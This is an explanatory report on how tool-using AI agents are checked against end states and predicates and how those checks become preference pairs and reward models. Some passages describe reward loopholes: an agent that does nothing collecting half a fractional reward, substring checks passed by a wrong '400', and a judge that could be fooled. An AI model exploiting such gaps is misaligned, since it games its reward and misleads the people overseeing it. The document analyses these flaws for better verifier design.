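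AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, simulates nine everyday applications, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, which the agent operates by writing programs. *ProST* (2025) describes the evaluation as a set of manually written assertions that must all hold for the final database. A comparison of benchmarks in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) adds that the tests cover unintended changes as well as completion. In the shop, one test would look for the refund of order 118 and another would confirm that the other orders are unchanged. The designer has to decide which changes are acceptable, and a test can ignore those that don't matter, such as a new log entry.

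How the tests are combined matters when they serve as a reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the fraction of tests passed as the reward when training agents on AppWorld, but required all tests to pass in evaluation. A fractional reward lets an agent learn from tasks it can't yet complete. However, a test for unintended changes also passes if the agent does nothing. With one test for the refund and one for side effects, an agent that immediately declares the task complete would get half the reward.

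### One predicate per requirement

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, split a task into separate requirements and write a small program for each. Such a program, called a predicate, returns true or false. An attempt is accepted when

$$\prod_{j=1}^{J} \mathbb{I}\big[v_j(\tau, s_H) = 1\big] = 1$$

where $v_1, \ldots, v_J$ are the predicates, $\tau$ is the trajectory, $s_H$ is the end state and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Because the formula multiplies the results, one failed requirement makes the whole product zero.

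The predicates take the trajectory as an input along with the end state, so they can also test things that leave no trace in the database. For the refund, a designer might write four of them, with `t` for the trajectory and `db` for the final database:

```python
lambda t, db: db.refund(118).method == "original_card"
lambda t, db: db.refund(118).amount == 40
lambda t, db: db.refunded_orders() == {118}
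lambda t, db: t.orders_looked_up() <= {118}
```

The third line requires 118 to be the only refunded order, which assumes that the shop had refunded none beforehand. The fourth lets the model look up only order 118. Predicates can also accept several outcomes. If a customer doesn't mind whether the refund goes to the card or a gift card, the first line can allow either, whereas τ-bench would need a more specific request that made only one of them right.

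### The refund under each design

The end-state check gives all four wrong refund attempts a zero, even though the wrong order and the gift card leave two different wrong databases. The broken JSON and the call without a method both leave the database unchanged, so the check can't distinguish them from each other or from a model that did nothing.

The designs differ more on whole trajectories. In the table, the reference trajectory looks up order 118 and then refunds it to the card. The model does the same, except for any differences listed in the first column. The τ-bench column assumes that the message to the customer must contain "40". The AppWorld column assumes one test for the refund and one for changes to other orders.

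| What the model did | Goal database and message (τ-bench) | State and results (BFCL) | Tests on the state (AppWorld) | The four predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the lookup | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Left out the method, read the error, tried again correctly | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Also refunded order 120 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Told the customer to expect 45 dollars | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
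| Also looked up a stranger's order | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The second row shows an advantage of outcome checks, which give full credit to a model that corrects its own mistake. Comparing single calls would have marked the first attempt wrong.

The last two rows show errors that leave the database unchanged. The wrong statement to the customer doesn't affect the records, so only a check on the messages will find it, and that check can be crude. τ-bench searches for the required text as a substring, so a message promising 400 dollars would pass a search for "40". Looking up a stranger's order breaches privacy, but the fourth predicate catches it only because somebody thought to forbid it. A shop could also log every access and treat the log as part of the state, but the comparison would then have to allow harmless lookups.

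### Making an environment fit for checking

Yuan and colleagues used this approach to collect training examples, and accepted 30,395 trajectories. Some came from environments adapted from existing systems, and the rest came from 191 synthesized domains in fields such as healthcare, retail and insurance. Four pieces of engineering make the verdicts meaningful.

First, the initial state must be restorable so that every attempt begins from the same data. If one model has already refunded order 118, the next has nothing left to refund. It might fail despite making the right calls, or pass only because the earlier refund is still recorded. Depending on the system, restoring the state may involve a database snapshot, a copy of the file system or a fresh container (an isolated environment that a program can delete and recreate). A program can also use this mechanism to return to the middle of a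 conversation and try another call, which is how Yuan and colleagues later obtained preference pairs.

The second is the removal of volatile fields. Two correct refunds made a minute apart have different timestamps and probably different transaction numbers, so a literal comparison of the databases would fail one of them. For the existing systems, the comparison is therefore

$$\phi_W(s'_H) = \phi_W(s_H)$$

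where $s_H$ is the recorded end state, $s'_H$ is the end state of the new attempt and $\phi_W$ removes the fields that are irrelevant to the task in environment $W$. Deciding which fields those are takes care. One of the accepted examples asks the model to move a reminder about a phone call to 10:00 on 17 January. Deleting every time from that database would let a reminder for the wrong day pass. Yuan and colleagues remove timestamps and temporary identifiers only when they don't affect the meaning of the task.

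The third step is to test the goal before the model acts. If a state-based predicate already holds in the initial state, the task is regenerated or revised. Without this check, a request to set a customer's notification preference to "push" would succeed without a single call if the setting was already "push". The verifier would then reward the model for doing nothing, and the model would learn nothing about using the tool from the accepted example. τ²-bench guards against the same mistake by testing that a problem persists until the last solution step.

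The fourth is an audit of each synthesized domain before any tasks are written. An executor calls the tools from various initial states, and an auditor compares the arguments, results, errors and changes of state with the domain's specification. Any inconsistency means revising the tool or the specification. Suppose `refund_order` returned "refunded" but wrote nothing to the database. Even a model that did everything right would fail every refund task. Finding the fault before writing the tasks means fixing one function instead of discarding hundreds of tasks.

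The audit checks a domain only against its own specification, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that synthesized environments may inherit the generator's assumptions. If the generator omits the rule that refunds should go back to the original card, the rule will be missing from the specification, the tool and probably the predicates, so the audit won't detect the omission. The audit also takes place before the predicates exist, so it can't check whether they cover everything the user asked for.

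Existing systems avoid part of this problem because somebody else wrote their rules. For these systems, Yuan and colleagues reverse the usual order and find an outcome before writing the request. A model explores the system, a program records what changed, and a language model then writes a request for that change. Every goal is reachable because the system has already been in that state. The program then restores the initial state, and a model attempts the request. The attempt counts only if it reaches the recorded outcome and passes two judges, which examine whether the calls, observations and final answer fit together and whether the trajectory is coherent.

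Combining environments creates new problems. Yuan and colleagues merged their domains into 246 larger worlds of two to four domains each. In one world, the inventory and order systems both had a tool called `get_product_by_id`, so the researchers gave each domain's tools and records separate names. They also had to link records between systems, because one system might identify a product by a number and another by a stock code.

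### Tasks that change nothing

When a customer asks what order 118 cost, the database should end in the same state it started in. It will do so whether the model looks up the price, invents one or never answers. For read-only tasks like this, an end-state check can detect unwanted changes but can't confirm that the task succeeded.

One way is to check the model's answer against the expected one. τ-bench does this with its required strings, which work best when they are distinctive. "54.04" is unlikely to appear by accident, but "40" could be part of an address. A model that correctly answers "forty dollars" would also fail a check for "40". Matching also doesn't show how the model got its answer. If a task has only two possible answers, guessing will be right about half the time.

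BFCL's test of results checks whether the model obtained the information, but not whether the model then told it to the user. A model could look up order 118, receive the price of 40 dollars, tell the customer it was 50, and still pass the turn.

During exploration, Yuan and colleagues' program stores the information that successful read operations return. The request is then written so that this information answers it. When another model attempts the task, its tool results and its final response must both be grounded in the stored observations. A lucky guess fails because no tool result supports it, and a wrong answer fails even if the lookup was correct. The method works because the initial state can be restored. If the task asked for the current price of Bitcoin from a live service, the stored observation would be out of date within minutes.

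Some requirements concern the conversation itself, and none of the three methods can check them. τ²-bench allows assertions in ordinary language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". A string search can't test that, so something that understands the conversation has to read it.

### What the environments cost

Building these benchmarks takes mostly skilled labour. Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench's databases, tools and policies by hand, and they describe annotating tasks as difficult work that requires a deep understanding of both the domain and the agents. *ProST* reports that AppWorld's developers needed 1,780 unit tests for the simulated applications themselves. For another benchmark in the style of τ-bench, *When Interfaces Speak* had a second annotator check every tool against the domain's rules and kept only those both annotators agreed on.

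Language models now do some of this work. For the telecom domain, Barres and colleagues had a model write the requirements, functions, mock database and unit tests, and people corrected the code until the tests passed. Composing tasks from parts then greatly reduced the labour per task. Fifteen groups of parts yielded 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses a balanced sample of 114.

Running the environment also costs money, especially if it includes a simulated customer. In 2024, a τ-bench retail task cost $0.38 for the agent, which was GPT-4o, and $0.23 for the customer. One attempt at each of the 115 tasks would therefore cost about $70. Yao and colleagues give a figure of around $200, which would fit three attempts. BFCL's users are scripted, so they add no cost. Kovalenko and Redchych ran Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model, through all 800 of BFCL's multi-turn conversations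 for $2.75, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for about $51. But a script can't answer questions, so a model that asks which card the customer means gets no reply.

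## How do the results of checks become preference pairs?

A verifier checks one response at a time, while DPO needs preference pairs. The simplest way to get them is to sample several attempts at the same request, run the verifier and pair every pass with every failure. If $k$ of $n$ attempts pass, there are $k(n-k)$ possible pairs. The five refund attempts from the online shop, one right and four wrong, yield four pairs. A request yields no pairs if the model gets it right every time or wrong every time.

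The four refund pairs aren't equally useful. Suppose the model writes the refund with broken JSON once in a million attempts. If training makes that a thousand times rarer and leaves the probability of the right refund unchanged, the DPO loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.406 (with $\beta = 0.1$), but the mistake was already too rare to matter to customers. The loss falls by the same amount if gift-card refunds drop from 30 per cent of attempts to 0.03 per cent, which would fix the shop's main problem. This is because the DPO loss depends on the factor by which each probability has changed since the start of training, however small the probability was at first. If a training set is full of mistakes that the model almost never makes, the loss can therefore fall while the model's behaviour hardly changes.

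The source of the mistake in the rejected response therefore matters. A response is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else.

### Where the rejected call comes from

TOUMAII, the dataset with the Bitcoin and Lisbon examples, uses mistakes that models made. Pötzsch and colleagues took the well-formed, successful conversations from Toucan, a collection of about 1.5 million recorded conversations with tools. They stopped each conversation just before a turn in which the assistant made one or more calls, and gave the history and the list of tools to six small models. The recorded calls became the chosen response, and a small model's response became the rejected one if it differed from them.

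This produced 9,648,704 candidate pairs, of which 4,515,503, or 46.8 per cent, remained after cleaning. The most common reason for removal, which applied to 2.8 million candidates, was that the small model's response scored the same as the reference. Another 1.65 million broke the rule against long text values. In 81,318, the rejected response contained calls that appear in a later turn of the recording, so the model may only have made them early. Some candidates broke more than one of these rules. Cleaning also removed 661,861 multi-turn pairs that duplicated single-turn ones.

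None of these rules involves running the rejected call, so a label shows that the call differs from the recording but not that it is wrong.

The kind of mistake depends on the model. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, mostly failed by not making a call, which accounted for up to 75 per cent of its rejected responses. The larger ones more often chose the right tool but got an argument wrong. In one pair, a user planning a trip to Tokyo next month asks for the average high and low temperatures in the week of travel. The reference response calls `get_weather` for Tokyo, while the smallest model wrongly replies that it has no access to real-time weather data, even though the tool was on its list. But the tool's definition, as printed, takes only a city, so the tool might return only today's weather. If so, the preferred response is a call that can't answer the question.

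For any one model in training, most of these mistakes are off-policy, meaning that other models made them. Pötzsch and colleagues tested the data on Granite-4.1-3B, a 3-billion-parameter IBM model that was also one of the six generators. Granite wrote about 590,000 of the rejected responses, or 13 per cent of the full dataset. Many of the others are probably mistakes it would rarely make.

It takes less work to start with a correct call and introduce errors. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built half of a preference set this way. They removed required arguments, changed values, or left out some of the calls when the right answer contained several. For the shop, the rejected copy might omit `method` or replace 118 with 181.

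A damaged copy of a call has a known fault. A call without a required argument always breaks the schema. A changed value is slightly less certain to be wrong, because it could be an acceptable alternative, such as "USD" for "usd". However, the model may never make these mistakes itself. In a refund call, a model is more likely to use another order number from the conversation than a random one, so a damaged copy with a random number may be too easy to reject.

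### Which step went wrong

A task with many calls raises another problem, because the verifier's result covers the whole attempt. Exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO; Yifan Song and colleagues, 2024) works with whole attempts. According to *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025), ETO starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples, and then uses exploration to collect failed trajectories. It pairs these with expert trajectories.

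When the two responses are trajectories, the quantity inside DPO's logistic function becomes a difference between two sums:

$$m = \beta \sum_{i} \log q(a_i^w) - \beta \sum_{j} \log q(a_j^l)$$

Here $a_i^w$ and $a_j^l$ are the model's turns in the chosen and the rejected trajectory, and $q$ is, as before, how many times more likely a turn has become since the start of training. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. If both trajectories begin with the same lookup of order 118, its term appears in both sums and cancels. Every turn from the first difference onwards affects the loss. If the failed trajectory refunds the order to a gift card and then truthfully tells the customer where the money went, training makes both the wrong refund and the truthful message less likely. It also makes any unnecessary step in the successful trajectory more likely.

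Chen and colleagues compared single steps instead when they trained their model TP-LLaMA in 2024. Their data came from ToolBench, a collection of search trees in which ChatGPT tried one call after another and returned to an earlier step whenever it gave up on a path. Their example tree has one successful path, through nodes 0, 9, 12, 13, 14 and 15, and four failed paths. Pairing the successful path with each failed one would give four pairs. They compared steps only where a failed path left the successful one. At node 0, step 9 is preferred to steps 1 and 3, and at node 9, step 12 is preferred to step 10, which gives three pairs. The whole collection produced 69,393 pairs this way.

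Chen and colleagues argue that comparing individual steps suits the way the model works, since it picks each call after seeing the last response. They also expect comparisons of whole paths to generalize poorly to new instructions and tools, because the model might learn only to tell right from wrong final responses to particular requests.

Their labels are still uncertain for two reasons. First, a path counted as successful when ChatGPT judged that it had enough information and called a function named "Finish with final answer", but its answer could still be wrong. Second, the rejected step may have been fine. Step 1 in the illustration led to a single failed path, and a different continuation might have worked.

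The search also gave the chosen steps an advantage. When ChatGPT returned to a node, the prompt listed the steps already tried there and asked for a different one. The search stopped at the first answer, so the chosen step was the last one tried, and ChatGPT wrote it with the alternatives listed in its prompt. Chen and colleagues removed these prompts from the training data, so their own model had to learn to prefer the chosen steps without seeing the list.

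### Two decisions from the same state

A restorable environment makes a cleaner comparison possible. Yuan and colleagues first trained their model, Davinci-Tool, to imitate their verified trajectories, and then used the synthesized environments to build pairs as follows:

1. The model attempts a task with greedy decoding, which means that it always writes the likeliest next token. Yuan and colleagues call this attempt the trunk.
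2. A program saves the state of the environment before each of the model's decisions and keeps up to ten of these points as forks.
3. At each fork, the decision from the trunk is one candidate. The model samples two more, this time with some randomness.
4. For each sampled candidate, the program restores the saved state and carries out the decision. The model then continues greedily until the task ends.
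5. The task's predicates give every finished trajectory a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail.
6. If one candidate at a fork earned a 1 and another a 0, those two decisions become a preference pair. Each fork contributes at most one pair.

In the shop, the trunk might contain a lookup of order 118 followed by a refund to a gift card. The program restores the state from just after the lookup, before any refund, and the model samples a refund to the original card instead. Once both attempts have run to the end, the predicate for the payment method fails for the gift card refund and holds for the original card refund, so the two refund calls form a pair.

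All ten forks share one run of the trunk, so a task needs at most 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 complete runs, which is a lot of computation for at most ten pairs. Yuan and colleagues ended up with 1,150 pairs.

DPO then trains only on the two decisions, which average 68 and 70 tokens after a shared context of about 3,340. What happens afterwards determines the label but is not part of the loss, so training doesn't make a truthful message after a wrong refund less likely. Both decisions come from the model itself, so the mistakes are on-policy and often subtle. Because the decisions are similar in length, the model can't do well on the pairs simply by preferring shorter or longer responses.

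### What greedy continuation does to the label

The greedy continuation removes one source of error from these labels and adds another. Suppose two decisions are equally good, and a randomly sampled continuation succeeds 60 per cent of the time after either. With one sampled continuation each, the outcomes would differ 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and each difference would create a preference pair by chance. With greedy decoding, only the decision at the fork is sampled, so if the environment is also deterministic, running the same decision again gives the same label.

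The drawback of using only the greedy continuation is that it has to represent all the possible ones. For example, 80 per cent of sampled continuations might succeed after decision A and only 30 per cent after decision B. If the greedy continuation happens to fail after A and succeed after B, the label favours B. That label is correct for this model under greedy decoding, but A is the better decision when the model samples.

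The labels also depend on the model's weaknesses. Suppose the model tends to pick the gift card whenever it has read the customer's profile, because the profile mentions one. Skipping the profile will then be labeled as better than reading it, even though a better model would have used the information well. That preference may help the current model, but it becomes outdated once training has removed the habit. Sampling several continuations for each candidate would let the program compare success rates, but it would take several times as much compute.

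The table compares the ways of building pairs.

| Pair | Source of the rejected response | What the label establishes | What becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded call and a model's different one (TOUMAII) | Six small models | The two responses differ | The different response, even if it is a valid alternative |
| Correct call and damaged copy (When2Call) | An edit | The copy has a known fault | A mistake that the model may never make |
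| Expert trajectory and failed one (ETO) | Exploration | The attempt as a whole failed | Every turn after the first difference |
| Steps on and off a successful path (TP-LLaMA) | ChatGPT's search | No path that the search tried from that step reached an answer | One step |
| Two decisions from a restored state (Davinci-Tool) | The model in training | Its greedy continuation fails after one and passes after the other | One decision |

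### What the pairs achieved

TP-LLaMA passed 65 per cent of ToolBench's test tasks on average, compared with 53 per cent for the same model after imitation alone. The gap was widest on tasks that combine tools from different categories, where the pass rate rose from 35 to 61 per cent. TP-LLaMA also needed fewer steps, 22.6 on average instead of 32.1. Chen and colleagues drew the data for both stages of training from the same kind of search tree, so different data is unlikely to explain the gain.

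Part of the improvement may be a greater tendency to finish, though, because the evaluation used nearly the same criterion for success as the one used to select successful paths for the training pairs. Following the original version of the benchmark, the evaluation counted a run as a pass if it ended with "Finish with final answer" and the answer contained no phrases such as "sorry". The gain was smaller in a separate comparison, in which ChatGPT judged the model's solutions against reference solutions. There, the model's win rate rose from 61 per cent before preference training to 65 per cent after it.

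Yuan and colleagues tested Davinci-Tool on three benchmarks that they had not used to build the pairs. Two appeared earlier in this report, and the third, MCP-Atlas, tests the use of many different tools offered through the Model Context Protocol.

| Benchmark | Original model | After imitation | After 1,150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (retail and telecom) | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
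| MCP-Atlas (89 tasks) | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating verified trajectories. The preference pairs added 2 to 3 points on each benchmark, which is a good result for so few examples, but these gains come from a small number of tasks. On MCP-Atlas, 3.4 points correspond to three tasks out of 89. On τ²-bench, the telecom score stayed at 96.5 and the whole gain came from retail, where the score rose from 73.7 to 79.8, or seven more tasks out of 114.

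The BFCL average combines gains and losses. In the missing-parameter category, where the user has left out something the call needs, the score rose from 47.0 to 55.0. In the missing-function category, where a necessary tool is absent, it fell from 63.0 to 61.5. With 200 conversations in each category, that fall is three conversations and could easily be chance. Yuan and colleagues compare the final model with the one before DPO, so their result doesn't show whether training the model further to imitate the winning decisions would have helped as much.

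TOUMAII has almost 4,000 times as many pairs, and its results were mixed. Pötzsch and colleagues trained Granite-4.1-3B four times from the same starting point, each time on a different slice of up to 50,000 pairs. Half of the loss was DPO and half was imitation of the chosen response. They did the same with training data from ToolRM (IBM), a project mainly intended to train reward models. The table gives the lowest and highest scores from the four runs.

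| BFCL measure | Untrained | ToolRM (IBM) data | TOUMAII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 37.76 | 35.63–36.57 | 36.58–37.58 |
| Live (questions written by people) | 76.54 | 75.13–75.35 | 77.42–77.79 |
| Multi-turn | 23.00 | 20.00–21.50 | 20.62–21.88 |
| Missing function | 20.00 | 19.00–23.00 | 14.50–17.50 |
| Memory | 33.55 | 26.67–29.89 | 33.33–35.70 |
| Relevance detection | 81.25 | 81.25 | 87.50 |
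| Irrelevance detection | 75.97 | 75.03–77.89 | 65.75–69.23 |

On live questions, the model averaged 77.55 with TOUMAII, a point above the untrained model. Pötzsch and colleagues describe their data as on a par with other high-quality preference data for tool calls, and the comparison supports that. But with both datasets, overall accuracy was slightly lower than the untrained model's in all four runs.

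The experiment is a limited test of the dataset. Each run used about 1 per cent of the pairs, and Pötzsch and colleagues dropped every example longer than 2,048 tokens. The length limit probably excluded many of the longer conversations, which may partly explain why multi-turn accuracy didn't improve.

The largest fall is in irrelevance detection, which tests whether the model refrains from calling a tool when none fits the request. It dropped by 7 to 10 points with TOUMAII, while the ToolRM (IBM) data barely changed it. The score fell with TOUMAII because every chosen response is a call and many of the rejected ones contain no call. A model can therefore get a large share of the pairs right by always calling a tool, and the data contains no pair in which the right response is to make no call. Pötzsch and colleagues also link the result to the lack of irrelevance examples. The rise in relevance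 detection, which tests whether the model makes a call when a tool does fit, is consistent with this explanation but is weaker evidence. The scores of 81.25 and 87.50 equal 13/16 and 14/16, so the difference may be a single question.

### When the right response is not a call

Correcting this requires pairs in which the chosen response asks a question or declines. A program can detect whether a response contains a call, but it can't determine from the response alone whether a call was appropriate. Dataset builders therefore start with a request whose correct call they know, then remove something the call needs. If they remove required information, the right response is to ask for it. If they remove the tool, the right response is to say that the task can't be done.

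For example, if the customer writes only "Refund order 118", the model should ask where to send the money. If the shop removes `refund_order` from the tool list, the model should say it can't issue refunds. The edit determines the label, so nobody has to judge the model's response.

Ross and colleagues built the other half of their preference set in this way. Each question comes with four responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and an admission that the model can't help. The direct answer is always wrong, because they selected questions that need a tool. One of the other three is correct, and a randomly selected wrong response becomes the rejected one. For the unanswerable questions, they had a language model write questions about something closely related to the tool that the tool can't provide, such as a student's grades when it has only the student's records. BFCL's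 irrelevant tools are often much less related to the question, which makes them easier to recognize as irrelevant.

A language model also rewrote the questions with missing information, so the accuracy of these labels depends on its edits. If the rewritten question still revealed the order's payment method, asking for it would be a mistake. Ross and colleagues estimate from a manual check of a sample that 92 per cent of the questions and 94 per cent of the answers are of good quality.

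When2Call trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in three ways: on existing tool-calling data only, on that data plus When2Call's correct answers, and on the existing data followed by preference training with RPO, a method related to DPO. The first column of results shows how often the models chose to call a tool when the prompt contained none.

| Model and training | Called a tool that didn't exist | Correct calls (BFCL live) | Irrelevance detection (BFCL) |
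|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, existing data | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, imitation of correct answers | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference pairs | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, existing data | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, imitation of correct answers | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, preference pairs | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Imitation taught the models to refrain from calling tools, but it also made them skip calls they should have made. Training on the preference pairs reduced unwanted calls further and did less harm to wanted ones. The 8-billion-parameter model got no worse at making wanted calls, while the smaller model still ended 4 points below where it started. Ross and colleagues had added the damaged calls to protect calling ability, but they trained on both halves of the preference data together, so the results don't show how much each half contributed.

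Jung and colleagues at the Korean company Kakao drew the same contrast more sharply. Their 16,794 pairs of whole dialogues penalize both calling a tool too soon and asking too many questions. They started from a complete request and derived two others, one with missing details and one without the necessary tool. They then used the dialogue that suits one request as the rejected dialogue for another. When details are missing, the model asks for them in the chosen dialogue and immediately calls the tool with invented values in the rejected one. When the request is complete, the model calls the tool in the chosen dialogue and asks needless questions or refuses in the rejected one.

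On a Korean test of tool dialogues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained by imitation asked for missing details correctly 63.9 per cent of the time. Training on the preference pairs raised this to 91.7 per cent and raised correct tool calls slightly, from 84.3 to 85.7 per cent. When Jung and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate only the chosen dialogues, correct questions rose to 80.6 per cent, but correct calls fell to 45.7 per cent. Apparently, without rejected dialogues to show when not to ask, the model learned to ask even when it didn't need to.

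The dialogues in a pair usually differ in length, which complicates the loss. A dialogue that asks for details has more turns than one that calls immediately, so the sum for the chosen side has more terms and the gap between the two sides can grow large without the model having learned much. For refusals, it is the rejected side that is longer. Jung and colleagues replace the sums with weighted averages:

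$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_i w_i \log q(a_i^w) - \beta \sum_j w'_j \log q(a_j^l) - \rho\Big)$$

The weights in each dialogue are normalized to add up to 1 and are larger for earlier turns. The constant $\rho$ is a margin: training keeps favoring the chosen dialogue until it leads the rejected one by more than $\rho$. The model asked correctly 91.7 per cent of the time with both, 77.8 per cent without the normalization, and 83.3 per cent without the margin.

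These figures all come from single runs on what seems to be a small test. The scores for declining impossible requests are all multiples of 1/23, so the improvement from 82.6 to 91.3 per cent is probably a difference of two questions. The score fell by the same amount for one of the company's own models, which has 8 billion parameters. Jung and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few refusals. By their counts, declining was the correct response in only 1,129 of the pairs, or 7 per cent.

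Asking a question is better than inventing an order number, but worse than making the right call when everything needed is there. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, build this ranking into their method, Relign. They give the model two extra actions, `ChangeTools` and `TalkToUser`, and rank its possible responses as

$$A_{\text{correct}} > A_{\text{indecisive}} > A_{\text{hallucinated}}$$

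where an indecisive action is one of the two extra ones, and a hallucinated action calls an unsuitable tool or uses invented arguments. The model first learns the new actions by imitation, from 10,000 examples of which 6,000 have the wrong tools or missing details. It then attempts tasks several times. Whenever its responses at a step fall into different classes, the better and the worse one can form a pair. These mistakes are on-policy, as in Davinci-Tool, but the label comes from examining the response itself and doesn't wait for the outcome.

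On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the share of hallucinated calls fell from 50.8 to 14.6 per cent. Imitation alone reduced it to 23.4 per cent. The share of tasks completed without a hallucinated result rose from 65.3 to 77.2 per cent.

A program can make only some of Relign's judgements. Rules detect invalid JSON and missing arguments, but GPT-4o judges whether a tool suits the task and whether an argument has a basis in the request. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's judgements agreed with human assessment 92.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also graded the final test, so if it wrongly accepts a certain kind of call, training can make such calls more common and the test will count them as correct.

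## What do learned reward models add to the checks?

Most requests have no stored reference for a program to compare a call with. When a customer of the online shop makes a new request, a program can still validate the call against the schema and run it, but an incorrect gift-card refund passes both checks. A learned reward model can score calls that have no reference. To train one, developers take requests that do have references, use a rule to label the calls as better or worse, and train the model to predict those labels from the conversation and the tool list alone. The main doubt is whether the model scores new calls by correctness or by resemblance to the references behind its training labels.

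### Learning from other models' mistakes

In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model ToolRM (IBM) on the mistakes of 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took requests with known correct calls from three public datasets, including APIGen's, and had each model write its own call. They discarded outputs that matched the reference exactly and kept one wrong output per request. This produced 180,000 pairs: 85,000 from single-turn requests, 85,000 from longer conversations and 10,000 in which the system lacked the information to respond.

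Because the datasets are public, the 11 models may have seen them in training and could reproduce the stored answers. Agarwal and colleagues wanted the mistakes that models make on unfamiliar tools, so they replaced function and parameter names with random strings and reordered the keys in each schema. In the shop, `refund_order` might become `xq7lm` and `method` might become `b42k`. A model would then have to work out what the tool does from the rest of the schema.

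The reward model itself starts as an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 or 14 billion parameters. Its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, gives way to a layer that outputs a single number. Written as a loss to minimise, the training objective for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \eta\,(r_w + r_l)^2$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the correct and the wrong call and $\eta$ is 0.01. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, for which scores of 3 and 1 are as good as scores of 1 and −1. The second term penalises pairs that aren't centred on zero: it adds 0.16 to the loss for 3 and 1, and nothing for 1 and −1. Centring helps when developers compare scores across different requests, since otherwise every call for one request could score higher than every call for another.

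In a prompt that Agarwal and colleagues print, a user asks about the risk of type 2 diabetes for somebody who weighs 150 pounds and is 5 feet 10 inches tall. The call gives the height as 68 inches instead of 70, but it still fits the schema because 68 is a whole number. With a reference, a program would find the error by comparing the two numbers. Without one, the reward model has to convert the height itself, and it can't write out any working because it outputs only a score.

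To test such models, Agarwal and colleagues built FC-RewardBench from BFCL's single-turn questions. Each of its 1,500 items contains a request, the available tools, a correct call and a wrong call written by one of 25 models. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the correct call higher. In 650 items the fault is a wrong argument value, such as 5 players instead of 6. Another 403 have the wrong function name, and 245 have the wrong number of calls. Only 124 have faults that parsing and schema validation are designed to catch: a faulty format, a missing required argument, an unknown argument or a wrong type.

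The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of ToolRM (IBM) beat every other model in the comparison. The LLM judges, with 70 to 685 billion parameters, all scored above 80 per cent. Most of the general reward models, trained on people's preferences between written answers, did worse. But the benchmark covers only the tool calls, and *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) points out that checking only names and arguments can miss a fluent final answer that contradicts the tool's output.

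### Picking the best of 32 attempts

In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ responses to a request, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. The model that writes the responses needs no further training. Agarwal and colleagues used $n = 32$ and reported an improvement of up to 25 per cent.

That figure is in percentage points and applies to the smallest model. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 39.5 per cent on five benchmarks with one greedy response, and 64.4 per cent when the 14-billion-parameter ToolRM (IBM) chose from 32 responses. This is slightly above the 63.8 per cent that Qwen3-32B averaged with one greedy response. However, the small model had to generate 32 responses, and a scorer more than twenty times its size had to score them all. Better models gained less. Qwen3-8B improved by 6.8 points, and the 32-billion-parameter version of xLAM-2, a series specialised in function calling,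 improved by 2.1.

On BFCL, the same scorer raised overall accuracy for every model, but the multi-turn results split by model family.

| Model writing the calls | Overall, greedy | Overall, best of 32 | Multi-turn, greedy | Multi-turn, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.74 | 61.05 | 10.25 | 14.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.65 | 67.14 | 26.38 | 31.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.19 | 70.61 | 38.25 | 39.62 |
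| xLAM-2-1B | 54.09 | 57.28 | 35.12 | 34.25 |
| xLAM-2-8B | 71.14 | 72.52 | 67.00 | 61.62 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 76.34 | 76.54 | 65.25 | 63.25 |

All the xLAM-2 models in the BFCL test got worse at multi-turn tasks, including a 3-billion version not shown here. Small selection errors may explain this, because one bad call can fail a whole conversation. A model whose greedy call is right 97 per cent of the time completes 74 per cent of ten-call tasks. If a scorer chooses the calls and is right only 96 per cent of the time, the model completes 66 per cent. Selection helps when the scorer's choice is better than the model's own first choice, and xLAM-2's first choices were already good. Agarwal and colleagues suggest giving future reward models information about the state of the tools and the environment.

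Scores from ToolRM (IBM) were also used to select training data. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned separately on 16,000 examples, on a random half of them, and on the half that ToolRM scored highest.

| Training data | Average of six benchmarks | API-Bank, level 1 | API-Bank, level 2 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 47.5 |
| All 16,000 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 63.5 | 61.3 |
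| Random 8,000 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 54.1 | 61.6 |
| Best-scored 8,000 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 61.3 |

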